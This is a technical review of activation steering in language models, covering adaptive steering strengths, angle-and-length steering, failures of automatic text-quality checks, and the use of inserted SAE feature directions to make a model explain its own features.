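The calculation suits Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained to route its predictions through named concepts (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Its concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the unembedding, so each concept's contribution to a logit is an exact term in a sum. Its library has more than 33,000 concepts, too many to tune by hand, but the formula requires only the model's weights.

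When a researcher steers an ordinary transformer at a middle layer, the vector's effect passes through later blocks and normalisation before it reaches the logits. The researcher then has to measure the change in the logits on sample prompts, and doubling the steering strength α may not double that change. Some target changes may be impossible to achieve, because the logits settle at fixed values when α becomes very large.

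The same change in logits can also affect the text by different amounts. Raising one token's logit by 3 multiplies its odds by about 20. This raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.69, which will usually change the text, but raises a probability of 0.0001 to only 0.002, which usually won't. The maximum logit change also doesn't reflect how many tokens are affected, so a vector that raises one token's logit by 3 counts as equally strong as one that raises 500 tokens' logits by 3.

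### Adapting the strength to each token

A fixed α applies the same steering strength to every token, although the theory implies that the best strength depends on the context. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the largest strength that keeps each activation within the normal range for the target behaviour.

The method first computes a difference-of-means vector from last-token activations on prompts where the model already shows the behaviour (positive prompts) and prompts where it doesn't. To describe the normal range, it reduces the activations to a few dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the positive activations. This distance is scaled by the spread of those activations, so a step counts as large in a direction where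 they vary little. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the activations fall.

Let u be an activation's position relative to the positive mean in these units, and w the steering vector in the same units. The rule is to take the largest α for which

‖u + αw‖² ≤ ε²

Expanding the square gives a quadratic condition, aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, with a = ‖w‖², b = 2 w · u and c = ‖u‖² − ε². Its larger root is

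α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

If the expression under the root is negative, no strength brings the activation into range, so the method uses α = −b/2a, which brings it as close as possible.

For example, take two dimensions, with ε = 2.5 and w = (1, 0). An activation at (−4, 1.5) has a = 1, b = −8 and c = 12, so α = 6 and the activation moves to (2, 1.5), on the boundary. An activation at (−1, 1.5) is already in range, but the rule still moves it to (2, 1.5), with α = 3, because it selects the largest α that leaves the activation in range. An activation at (−4, 3) can't reach the range, so the rule sets α = 4 and moves it to (0, 3).

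Vogels and colleagues steer only at layers where the vector separates the two groups of prompts well (an F1 score above 0.7). They compare their method with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA, an earlier adaptive method that sets the strength from a classifier's predicted error and doesn't steer when that error is below a threshold. The table gives each method's steering score, averaged over seven multiple-choice and classification datasets. Higher scores are better.

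| Model | In-Distribution Steering | MERA | Fixed, 1.5 | Fixed, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

The new method had the highest average on five of the six models, but it failed in some individual cases. On MMLU with the larger Qwen model, for example, it scored −0.49, against 0.04 and 0.07 for the fixed strengths. The comparison with fixed steering is also weak, because a full sweep might have found a better fixed value than 1 or 1.5.

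The method defines the normal range using the last tokens of prompts but applies it at every token position, including in generated text, where activations may differ for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. The range also doesn't account for movement in the dimensions that PCA drops.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a classifier to decide how much of the steering each token should get. For each layer, they train a logistic classifier to separate text with an unwanted behaviour, such as toxicity, from a control set that steering should leave alone. Its output g(h) is a number between 0 and 1. If T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, the new activation is

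h′ = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

For additive steering, where T(h) = h + αv, this simplifies to h + g(h) αv. With α = 10, a token that the classifier scores at 0.9 gets a strength of 9, and one scored at 0.05 gets 0.5. In their example, a pear vector applied at a fixed strength adds pears to text on any subject, while the scaled version does so only when the prompt is about fruit.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that this consistently improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving performance, including against MERA. An overall α is optional because it could be merged into the classifier's output, but keeping it makes the method easier to compare with existing ones. The method's accuracy depends on the classifier. They train it on averages over whole texts because they have no labels for individual tokens, and a poor classifier outputs values near 0.5, which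 gives every token about half the steering. They suggest skipping layers where the classifier's accuracy is low. In another version, they train the classifier and the steering together. Without a penalty for changing the control activations, that version learned to steer almost everything at full strength.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also tests a geometric version of the idea. The method measures each token's projection p, the distance its activation extends along the steering direction, and compares it with a classifier's boundary m. It leaves tokens above the boundary unchanged and moves a token below it by 2(m − p), which reflects it to the other side. With m = 2, a token at −1 moves to 5, while a token at 1.9 moves only to 2.1. This method preserved benchmark performance best and produced the least repetition.

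A related method moves every token below the boundary to one fixed target. When the researchers used it to steer Llama towards honesty, Llama's benchmark performance fell. Tokens from neutral prompts lay near or below the honesty boundary, so steering also changed text unrelated to honesty.

### Setting angle and length separately

Adding a vector changes both the stream's direction and its length, so a single α controls two things at once. Aparin and Gaintseva separate them. Let r be the length of the activation, s the steering direction scaled to length 1, and q the direction of whatever part of the activation is at right angles to s. They set the steered activation to

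h′ = βr (γs + √(1 − γ²) q)

Here γ is the target cosine similarity between every token's activation and s, and β multiplies the activation's length. When β = 1, the activation rotates and keeps its length.

The activation (3, 4) from the first section has length 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 to s = (1, 0). Using the formula to rotate it to a similarity of 0.8 gives (4, 3), which still has length 5. Reaching the same similarity by addition requires α = 2.33 and gives (5.33, 4), which has length 6.67. The two results point the same way, but rotation reduces the part of the activation perpendicular to s from 4 to 3, while addition keeps it at 4.

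Aparin and Gaintseva compared six methods on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first tested whether an activation's direction or its length carries the concept. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the full activation, while those given only the length were near chance. This supports steering by angle, at least for these concepts.

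Length still affected the damage. At γ = 0.7, increasing β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, which is a drop in cross-entropy of about 0.59 nats per token. Scores for the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all values of β. The largest β tested, 1.2, was the best in every split of the data at γ = 0.7, so the optimum could be higher.

They suggest that a longer vector gives the model more room to represent the concept alongside everything else. This explanation is incomplete, because normalisation gives the next block almost the same input whatever β is. But extra length does make it harder for later blocks to change the residual stream's direction, so it would limit the damage if steering distorts their outputs, though the experiments don't test this.

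Keeping the length constant did not guarantee quality. Rescaling the stream to its original length after ordinary addition made little difference. Rotating every token by the same angle also preserved length, but gave much higher perplexity at large strengths. How the change is distributed across tokens therefore matters too. One drawback of a fixed γ is that it turns a token away from the concept if the token already exceeds the target similarity.

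Aparin and Gaintseva offer no automatic way to choose β for a new model, layer or task. They used only difference-of-means vectors and steered at one layer, three-quarters of the way through each model. Their method requires sweeping two numbers instead of one, though each has a clearer meaning than α.

### How quality checks fail

Researchers using any of these rules still need to detect when steering has degraded the text, and common automatic checks can miss it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a standard detector that flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. When they steered Qwen with three features together at a coefficient of 500, the detector flagged none of the responses to everyday requests such as a soup recipe. Lexical diversity in those responses was 35% of its unsteered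 level, and all of them failed a stricter test for repeated five-word sequences and low diversity.

The detector misses this kind of text because the repeated units are phrases. When steered with the AI-disclaimer feature at a strength of 500, Qwen wrote grammatical sentences about pondering the nature of self-examination, then wrote nearly the same sentences again. The detector flagged none of the 96 responses, but only 12 passed the stricter test, compared with 89 without steering.

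Lexical diversity, in turn, misses failures that the standard detector catches, because random words are diverse. With the same three features at −1,000, diversity was 0.95 times baseline, although the detector flagged 30.6% of the responses. Another set of three features raised diversity to 1.17 times baseline, while the detector flagged 54.2%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend adding a diversity measure to the detector, but they chose the thresholds for their stricter test by inspection and haven't calibrated them against human ratings.

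Another common check is the likelihood of the steered text under the unsteered model. Researchers average −ln p over the text's tokens, assuming that broken text will be improbable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used this check when they screened the 50 Qwen features most associated with introspective answers, looking for features that switched the model from one coherent style to another. They generated 12,000 responses at five coefficients. A feature counted if the frequency of its usual vocabulary fell at least 30 percentage points from its peak, the standard detector flagged fewer than 10% of responses, and the average −ln p stayed below twice its unsteered value.

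Only one feature passed, and its text was a junk string of words separated by commas, so no word directly followed itself. The ratio of distinct words to total words had fallen from 0.62 to 0.09. The text easily passed the likelihood check, with values of 0.41 and 0.49 against 0.33 without steering, because repetitive text is easy to predict. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also required a minimum lexical diversity and a minimum share of letters, no feature passed.

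They also argue that the likelihood check rejects real changes of style, since an unexpected style is improbable by definition. For example, text steered with the AI-disclaimer feature at 500 scored 6.8 times the unsteered value. The reasoning is sound, but the example is weak because most of that text was also repetitive. The screen gives much better evidence that the check accepts bad text than that it rejects good text. The check does catch some failures, though. Steering with the three features together at −500 filled recipes with invented codes, and the responses averaged 4.4 times the unsteered value, while the standard detector flagged only 4.2% of them.

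Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran a second screen for any large change in the nouns the model used. They took the ten most changed cases that passed the improved quality check and ran two verifiers on each. Every verdict was that the text had degenerated, although the verifiers were told to reject by default. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that Qwen starts repeating phrases at the strengths needed to change its style, so the screen can't show how common such switches are in other models. They haven't repeated the screen on Gemma or Llama, whose text stayed diverse at the strengths where their style changed.

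Some of the problems with using likelihood to judge steered text come from the choice of reference model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses an unsteered model whose system prompt asks for the target behaviour, so honest text no longer gets a low likelihood just for being honest. Repetition is still easy to predict under that prompt, and the study measures it separately. Aparin and Gaintseva measure the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia passages. This avoids rewarding repetitive output, but it doesn't directly measure the quality of the steered model's own writing.

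## Asking a model to explain an inserted feature

When a researcher steers a model too strongly, a human reader can usually see that the text is broken, even if an automatic check misses it. Errors are harder to notice when the model is asked to explain an inserted feature, because a model that receives a badly scaled vector often still writes a fluent but wrong definition.

### Inserting activations into a new prompt

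Two groups developed the underlying technique at about the same time. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) builds on a chat model's ability to summarise a passage in its prompt. It replaces the passage with an activation from another run of the same model and asks the model to summarise that.

Chen and colleagues usually gave LLaMA-2-70B-Chat a prompt containing five copies of a placeholder token, and the model's answer began with a promise to summarise the message. At layer 3, they overwrote the activation at each placeholder with the one they wanted to interpret, which could come from a different layer. The model then generated text as usual, with the replacement in place for every new token. They hypothesise that an activation from another layer can be used this way because all layers add to the same residual stream, which would give them a shared format. Self-explanation of SAE features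 relies on the same assumption.

To test the method, researchers had the model read a sequence of actions in a text game, took the activation at the last mention of an object, and asked which of two states the object was in. The answers were right about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer the activation came from, compared with about 50% for guessing. A linear classifier needed about 100 labelled examples to do equally well.

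One problem was that the model kept writing after it had described the activation. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held only Mount Everest, with the rest following from those two words. Chen and colleagues therefore give each token of the answer a relevancy score:

relevancy = P(token | prompt, earlier answer, inserted activation) − P(token | prompt, earlier answer)

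Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.60 with the activation and 0.01 without it, while "attraction" has 0.80 and 0.78. The scores are the differences, 0.59 and 0.02, so the activation accounts for nearly all of the probability of "Everest" but hardly affects "attraction".

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) describes a general framework that covers this and many other methods. The researcher chooses a prompt, a model to read the vector, the position and layer at which to insert it, and a function to apply to it first. For example, inserting a country's activation in place of X in the prompt "The capital of X is" tests whether a model can get from that activation to the country's capital. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted activations from the last token of "Alexander the Great", the model described Great Britain for an early layer, the Great Depression for a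 later one, and finally Alexander.

When a model explains an inserted vector, the layers after the insertion can add information, so the vector may not have contained everything in the answer. The answer does show that the rest of the model's computation can produce it from the vector, without any other information from the original text.

### The procedure for SAE features

In August 2024, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, applied the technique to SAE features, mostly in Google's Gemma 2B. Their procedure has three steps:

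1. Write a prompt that asks "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and start the model's answer with "The meaning of the word 'X' is", followed by an opening quotation mark.
2. At layer 2, replace the activation at each X with s · d, where d is the feature direction and s the insertion scale.
3. Let the model generate as usual, and read the continuation as the feature's description.

They report that inserting the vector at layer 0, or in place of the token's embedding, works as well.

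In *Patchscopes* terms, f multiplies the vector by s. *SelfIE* didn't need this step because its vectors came from real runs and already had lengths that the model produces. A feature direction is a learned weight vector, and its length doesn't indicate how long an activation should be at X, so a researcher has to choose s.

Unlike auto-interp, self-explanation needs no collection of texts on which the feature fires, and it runs only the model under study instead of a larger explainer. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the two methods make different mistakes, so a researcher can benefit from reading both descriptions. They weren't confident that self-explanation should replace auto-interp.

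### What goes wrong at low and high scales

Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the answers were very sensitive to s. At low scales, the model gave a wide range of contradictory explanations for the same feature. At high scales, it gave generic ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific", which is true of almost any X because the prompt has already called X a word. Generic answers are easy to recognise, but the low-scale failure is harder to catch because each answer is specific and the contradictions appear only when several are compared.

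*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a Llama model of a feature that seems to fire on code defining event handlers, the functions a program runs when something happens. The model explained the feature as a small hill or mound of earth at scale 1, a device that detects and reports an event, such as an alarm, at scale 2, and a formal meeting at scale 3. The alarm has some connection to event handlers, but a reader couldn't tell from the wording of the three answers that one is closer than the others. Pepper and colleagues chose this example to show the contrast with their own method, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

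Their scales of 1 to 3 aren't comparable with the values in the tens that Kharlapenko and colleagues used on Gemma, because the models and insertion layers differ. Even within one model, different features need different scales, and most produce accurate answers only within a narrow range. A researcher therefore has to read answers at many scales or rank the scales automatically. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried ranking them by self-similarity and first-token entropy. Later, Pepper and colleagues trained replacements for the hand-set scale, and others fine-tuned the explaining model, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025).

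An inserted vector can also steer the model's answer instead of being described in it. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a follow-up forum post, applies self-explanation to a direction in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini that controls whether the model refuses requests. Some of the answers described the direction as "not interested" or "refusing to deal with a situation". Another was itself a refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", and at large scales the model seemed to refuse the request for an explanation. Because the vector caused this refusal, it is good evidence of what the direction does to the model's output, but a reader who mistook it for an ordinary safety response would learn nothing about the direction.

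### Why scale matters despite normalisation

Normalisation gives the first block after the insertion nearly the same vector at any scale that isn't close to zero. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the signal at low scales may be too weak for the model to detect, but this can't be true of the first block.

The scale makes a difference after that, because it determines how far the blocks' additions turn the stream away from the feature direction. Suppose the feature direction has length 1, and the additions have a combined length a and lie at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the stream and the feature direction is then

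cos = s / √(s² + a²)

With a = 30, the similarity is 0.32 at scale 10, 0.71 at scale 30 and 0.96 at scale 100. The additions accumulate over the layers, so the similarity keeps falling. If their combined length reaches 90 at a later layer, the similarity there is 0.11 at scale 10 and 0.74 at scale 100.

This affects the answer because later tokens read the stream at X through attention in every layer. At scale 10, they can read the feature direction clearly only in the first block or so. After that, they mostly read what the blocks have added at X. Part of this may be a response to the feature, but part comes from the prompt, which gives little information about X except that it is a word. The prompt still calls for a definition, so the model writes one. At scale 100, later tokens read something close to the bare feature direction in every layer. In ordinary text, the early layers add context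 to a token before the later layers read it, but at this scale those additions are small compared with the feature direction. That may be why the explanations become generic.

This account is an inference from the architecture, and the lengths in the example are invented. In a real model, what the blocks add need not be at right angles to the feature direction. If a block responds to a feature by adding more of the same direction, the similarity at low scales will be higher than the formula gives. The account fits Kharlapenko and colleagues' remark that the best scale can vary with the length of the residual stream. It doesn't by itself explain why two features in the same model need different scales, which would require the blocks to respond to the two features differently.

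The best scale differs between features, so a single scale computed for the whole model can't replace the search. One reader asked, in the comments on *Self-explaining SAE features*, whether the best scale makes the inserted vector about as long as the other token activations in the prompt. A researcher could then compute the scale from their average length, but every feature in a model would get the same one. That scale is still a sensible place to start because, by the argument above, a vector of ordinary length would turn about as much as an ordinary token's activation does.

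*Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) reports a related effect with the outputs of single feedforward blocks, inserted into a prompt in the same way. One output came from a prompt in which the token "Wales" came to stand for a British princess. Without amplification, the model explained it as "Tesla, Car Company". With amplification, the explanation became "Royalty Title of a Woman". Jacobi and Niv conclude that the features in these outputs are too weak for the model to interpret on their own, which fits the idea that later additions overwhelm a short vector. They also warn that too large a multiplier may distort the vector. Multiplication doesn't change a vector's direction, so any distortion must arise in the layers that process it.

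### Recovering the meaning but not the word

Even at a good scale, the model's explanation can fail to capture what activates the feature. One Gemma feature has all its strongest activations on the word "compile" and activates weakly on some synonyms. Auto-interp identified it as a "compile" feature, while self-explanation gave the word's broader meaning but not the word itself. The self-explanation is only partly faithful to what activates the feature, because it would lead a reader to expect equally strong activations on synonyms.

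The prompt may be partly responsible. It asks for a definition, and a good definition avoids the word it defines.

The problem is worse for features that respond to spelling. Another Gemma feature fires only on words that start with "Char". The model's explanations included "a give or gift", which Kharlapenko and colleagues trace to "charity", and a phrase about something beautiful, pleasant or charming. Each fits the meaning of one word in the set, but the researchers point out that it is practically impossible to work out from these answers that the feature responds to those four letters.

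To recover the word itself, they also tried prompting the model to repeat "X" four times exactly as written. They start the answer with a numbered list whose first three items are "X", and the model fills in the fourth. As before, they insert the feature direction at every X. This worked to some extent on the "Char" feature, and it is a useful complement to the first prompt, which elicits the word's meaning.

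Failures of the repeat prompt are also easier to spot, because the model usually outputs a blank or the word "repeat", probably copied from the instruction. When the prompt fails completely, the model does this at most scales and produces unrelated tokens at the rest. One reader of the post asked about inserting the vector at several adjacent placeholders, as in *SelfIE*. The researchers replied that they had tried this with the repeat prompt, to get answers longer than one token, and it hadn't worked well. As far as they remembered, it hadn't helped much with the meaning prompt either.

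### Sensitivity to the prompt

The wording around X also affects the answer. Another reader of *Self-explaining SAE features* tested a feature for "mission" and found that replacing "word" in the prompt with "concept" or "number" slightly changed the explanations at higher scales. They also noticed that these explanations drifted towards letters and characters, as if the model were still describing the letter X.

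That could happen even though the procedure overwrites X. When the insertion is at layer 2, attention in the earlier layers may already have passed information about the original letter to the tokens after X. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) warns of "placeholder contamination" and recommends placing the insertion late in the prompt, presumably because fewer tokens then follow it. It adds that there are no general guidelines yet for designing these prompts.

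The reader cut the prompt down to little more than the placeholder and replaced "X" with a special token that stands for unreadable text. The reader estimated that the model then produced the exact token for the "Char" feature about 80% of the time. Five of the six sample answers contain "char", but their definitions include "a quantity of something" and "a sheet of felt". The new prompt made the word easier to recover but did not make the definitions more reliable. Inserting the vector at an earlier layer also gave clearer answers, as one would expect if the original placeholder was interfering.

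In another experiment, the reader gave the model five to ten texts that activate the feature, replaced the key word with the inserted vector, and asked what the word was. The model answered "compile" every time at scales from 10 to 100, a far wider range than the original prompt allows. This result is hard to interpret because a model could probably guess the word from a few such texts without the vector. One of them, for example, was about web beacons used to do something to "information about your interaction with such emails". The method also requires activating texts, and one of the main advantages of self-explanation is that it doesn't need them.

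A simpler test gives better evidence that the inserted vector influences the model's answers. The reader averaged the directions of two Gemma features, one for France and one for capital cities. The model's answers pointed to Paris, though some referred to regional capitals or to towns in general. The reader had less success with some of the complex features in the original post. A feature that Kharlapenko and colleagues describe as representing opposites produced references to the People's Republic of China in both the reader's notebook and theirs. The reader suspected that the notebook had loaded the wrong version of the model.

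## Similarity between inserted and later activations

The reader who averaged the France and capital-city vectors could see from the answers that both had influenced the model. A researcher with thousands of features needs a number that indicates this instead. Kharlapenko and colleagues first tried self-similarity, the cosine similarity between the inserted activation and a later one. Studies of steering often report a different cosine similarity, between an activation before and after steering. The two are easy to confuse, but they move in opposite directions as the steering strength increases.

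| | Self-similarity | Steered–unsteered cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | the feature direction with an activation | an activation with its own steered version |
| Measured at | a later layer, at the last prompt token | the steered layer, at a steered token |
| As strength grows | usually rises | falls |
| A low value suggests | little of the feature direction arrived | steering turned the stream a long way |

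### A signal at the last prompt token

Self-similarity is the cosine between the feature direction d and the residual stream at layer 16, at the last token of the explanation prompt:

self-similarity(s) = cos(d, h₁₆(s))

Here s is the insertion scale. Gemma 2B has 18 layers, so layer 16 is close to the output. Kharlapenko and colleagues reasoned that if the model picks up the signal, it should store that signal somewhere in the context it uses to write the explanation. The last prompt token, the quotation mark that opens the model's answer, is the obvious place to look because the model predicts the first word of the answer from there.

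The quotation mark also has an advantage over the placeholder X. The residual stream at X resembles the feature direction simply because the researcher put it there. Since the vector is inserted only at X, the direction can reach the quotation mark only if attention carries it there. A rise in similarity at the quotation mark therefore shows that later computation has read the vector.

The values are small because the stream at the last token also represents everything else used to predict the next token. If the stream there has length 100 and attention adds a component of length 2 along the feature direction, the cosine is about 0.02, whereas at X it can be close to 1.

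A low self-similarity is harder to interpret, because the measure detects only the part of the signal that reaches the last token in its original direction. Attention multiplies what it reads by learned matrices before adding it to the residual stream, which can change its direction. The model could therefore use information from the inserted vector even if the stream at the last token is orthogonal to d.

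### Why it keeps rising

Kharlapenko and colleagues found that self-similarity continues to rise as the scale increases, even after the explanations have turned generic, so its peak does not identify the best scale.

At X, similarity should rise as the vector gets longer, because a long enough vector dominates the residual stream in every later layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a limit for very strong steering, but it assumes that every token position gets the vector, so it doesn't extend this result to the last prompt token. That token gets only what attention brings from X, and this contribution is bounded because attention reads a normalised stream.

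The contribution can still become purer, because at higher scales attention reads little from X besides the feature direction. If the learned matrices roughly preserve that direction, the similarity at the last token will rise towards a plateau, and nothing in this process would make it fall when the answer loses its content. The loss of surrounding context at X may even cause both the generic answers and the higher similarity. This explanation is inferred from how transformers work, and the experiments did not test it.

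The shape of the self-similarity curve may be informative, as well as its height. One reader of the post noticed that in several plots, self-similarity followed a smooth curve that flattened as the scale increased, except for a middle stretch that bent the other way. The correct explanations seemed to lie within that stretch. Kharlapenko and colleagues replied that they often saw this pattern but weren't confident enough to propose a rule, partly because random spikes and a gradual rise at large scales sometimes obscured it. They rank scales by combining self-similarity with entropy, and use self-similarity alone to find features that the method can't explain at any scale.

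### A threshold for failed explanations

To find these features, Kharlapenko and colleagues take each feature's highest self-similarity across all scales. A low peak often indicates a feature that the method can't explain well. They report that a peak above about 0.01 generally means the model explained the feature successfully.

The threshold would wrongly reject some features and wrongly accept others. It would reject feature 2060 from the layer-12 SAE, described as a reference from "the first" to "the second". This feature has low self-similarity, yet the meaning prompt and the repeat prompt both captured some of its meaning. The threshold would accept feature 8912, associated with "Sara" and "trace", which has high self-similarity even though neither prompt captured its meaning.

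The result for feature 2060 is what we would expect if attention had carried the information over in a changed direction. For feature 8912, the original direction seems to have arrived, but the model couldn't put it into words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* argues that models sometimes need fine-tuning to gain this ability. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't say how common either error is. Switching from the meaning prompt to the repeat prompt doesn't solve the problem, because self-similarity is usually only slightly higher and the curve often looks similar.

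Features from different layers also have different average scores, so Kharlapenko and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each combination of SAE layer and measurement layer. Part of the reason may be that the residual stream vector gets longer with depth. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that its length grew exponentially in every model tested, though the growth pattern differed even within one model family. A component of length 2 gives a cosine of 0.02 in a vector of length 100, but only 0.005 in one of length 400. This would explain why the measurement layer matters, but not why features from different SAEs score differently when measured at the same layer. That may be because layers represent the same concept along somewhat different directions, so a feature direction from one layer fits another layer less well.

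Another problem is that 0.01 is small compared with the cosines that arise by chance. The cosine between a fixed vector and a random one averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√D in a space of D dimensions. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared random directions with a steering vector in Qwen3-14B, whose stream has 5,120 dimensions, and measured a standard deviation of 0.014. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 0.02 for Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions, for which the formula gives 0.022. With that standard deviation, about a third of random directions would have a cosine above 0.01 even if nothing had been inserted.

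Real activations and feature directions aren't random, so the true proportion in Gemma could be higher or lower. The threshold may still separate good features from bad ones on the layers where Kharlapenko and colleagues tried it. But a score of 0.01 isn't by itself evidence that a signal arrived. If a feature already scores 0.015 at scale 0, a peak of 0.02 means the insertion added only 0.005.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) avoids both problems. The researchers add a direction at one site in the model and measure the resulting shift at a later site, which excludes whatever was already there. They then compute the cosine between that shift and a target direction, and repeat the procedure with random vectors of the same average length. Across 19 pairs of sites, the cosines for the random vectors stayed at the noise floor, which provides a baseline for the other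 cosines. The same method would work for self-explanation if a researcher subtracted the last-token activation at scale 0, then compared each feature with random directions inserted at the same scale.

### How far steering moves an activation

The steered–unsteered cosine compares the residual stream at one token and layer before and just after a researcher adds a vector. The feature direction affects it only through that added vector. Researchers usually report the cosine with the norm ratio, which is the steered length divided by the original length.

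Both follow from Pythagoras' theorem when the added vector is at right angles to the stream. Let the stream h have length n and the added vector have length c. The steered stream has length √(n² + c²), so

norm ratio = √(n² + c²) / n = √(1 + (c/n)²)

The dot product of h and the steered stream is n², because the added part contributes nothing to it. Dividing by the two lengths gives

cos = n² / (n √(n² + c²)) = 1 / norm ratio

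In this case the cosine and the norm ratio contain the same information, but in general they don't. For example, adding a vector exactly along h changes the length and leaves the cosine at 1. A cosine reported without a norm ratio therefore leaves out the change in length, which can matter, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that extra length at a fixed angle greatly reduced perplexity.

When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with the philosophy-of-mind feature at −1,000, they measured a norm ratio of 1.57 and a cosine of 0.64. The formulas give very different predictions depending on the average length used for n.

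| Length of the stream | Norm ratio | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 840 (mean over generated text) | 1.55 | 0.64 |
| 1,577 (mean over the prompt) | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| Measured | 1.57 | 0.64 |

The shorter length fits almost perfectly, even though Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took the measurements over prompt tokens. One or two very long vectors in the prompt could explain this by raising the mean. In an invented example, nine tokens have vectors of length 780 and a tenth has a vector of length 8,750, which gives a mean length of 1,577. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to each gives an average norm ratio of 1.56 and an average cosine of 0.65. Adding one of length 500 instead gives 1.17 and 0.86, close to the measured values of 1.17 and 0.85 at −500. A mean of 1,577 is therefore compatible with the measurements if most tokens' vectors are about half that long.

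### Same geometry, different text

If steering damaged text only by pushing activations too far from their normal positions, two interventions with the same norm ratio and cosine should do similar damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this with three ways of steering Qwen:

- the philosophy-of-mind feature alone at −1,000;
- that feature together with the AI-disclaimer and wonder features, each at −500;
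- 50 random directions, each at −1,000.

They used six prompts: three questions about the model's interests, and one request each for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre.

The three features together filled recipes with invented codes, but these recipes often kept their layout. One was headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave its level as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". The researchers wrote a detector for such placeholder text. It flags a response that has at least two bracketed codes in capitals, such as "(CCL)", or a number in the "Vc." format.

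| Condition | Norm ratio | Cosine | Placeholder text | Flagged by standard detector | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Three features together | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Random directions | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |

The three features together had a clearly higher rate of flagged responses than random directions, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.8% to 18.7% and 0.11% to 0.54% respectively. Manual inspection widens the gap, because all seven flagged responses from the three features contained invented text, while only one of the six from random directions was even borderline. Most of the other five were ordinary abbreviations, such as "fiscal year (FY)", or repetitive loops in brackets. The evidence that three features cause this problem more often than one is weaker,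 because the single feature's interval of 0.2% to 6.0% overlaps with the interval for all three.

The placeholder text was also concentrated in a few prompts. Four of the seven cases were among the 12 soup recipes generated, whereas random directions produced placeholder text in 2 of 400 recipes. None of the engine explanations contained it, but they repeated "high-pressure" over and over.

Random directions also damaged text. The standard detector flagged twice as many of their responses as in the other conditions, and they reduced lexical diversity by a third. Random steering often changed the subject but kept the task recognisable, so 31 of 40 recipes in a pilot still included olive oil or tomato. The researchers seem to have taken the placeholder detector's "Vc." pattern from the joint outputs, which would favour finding the effect there. The experiment shows that interventions with nearly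 the same geometry can damage text in different ways, but not that one does more damage overall.

Another possible explanation was that suppressing any three meaningful features would produce placeholder text. To test this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose features that were active on the everyday prompts but not specific to either type of prompt. They formed five triples that shared no features. Each triple matched the original in the length of its summed vector and in having nearly perpendicular directions. At −500, none of the 360 responses contained placeholder text, but the standard detector flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of the responses for each triple, compared with 4.2% for the original three. The placeholder text is therefore specific to the original features, even though other triples did as much damage or more by other measures.

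Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are individually replaceable but jointly necessary for filling a text with real content. Removing two at a time partly supports this, since it left most recipes and tyre instructions readable, though every pair broke the engine explanation. "Necessary" is still too strong, because adding −500 times a direction differs from switching the feature off. The philosophy feature's average activity was only about 12 higher in introspective responses than in everyday ones. Unless its direction was very long before the researchers scaled it to length 1, a coefficient of −500 pushes the stream far beyond the point where the feature is absent. Clamping all three features to zero would test more directly whether the model needs them.

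### The control on Gemma and Llama

On Gemma, the researchers combined three features related to AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans, whose directions are almost exactly at right angles to each other. With each feature at +200, the summed vector has a length of about 345, so they compared it with five random directions at the same length. The norm ratio was 1.29 for the summed vector and 1.24 for the random directions, and the cosine was 0.81 for both.

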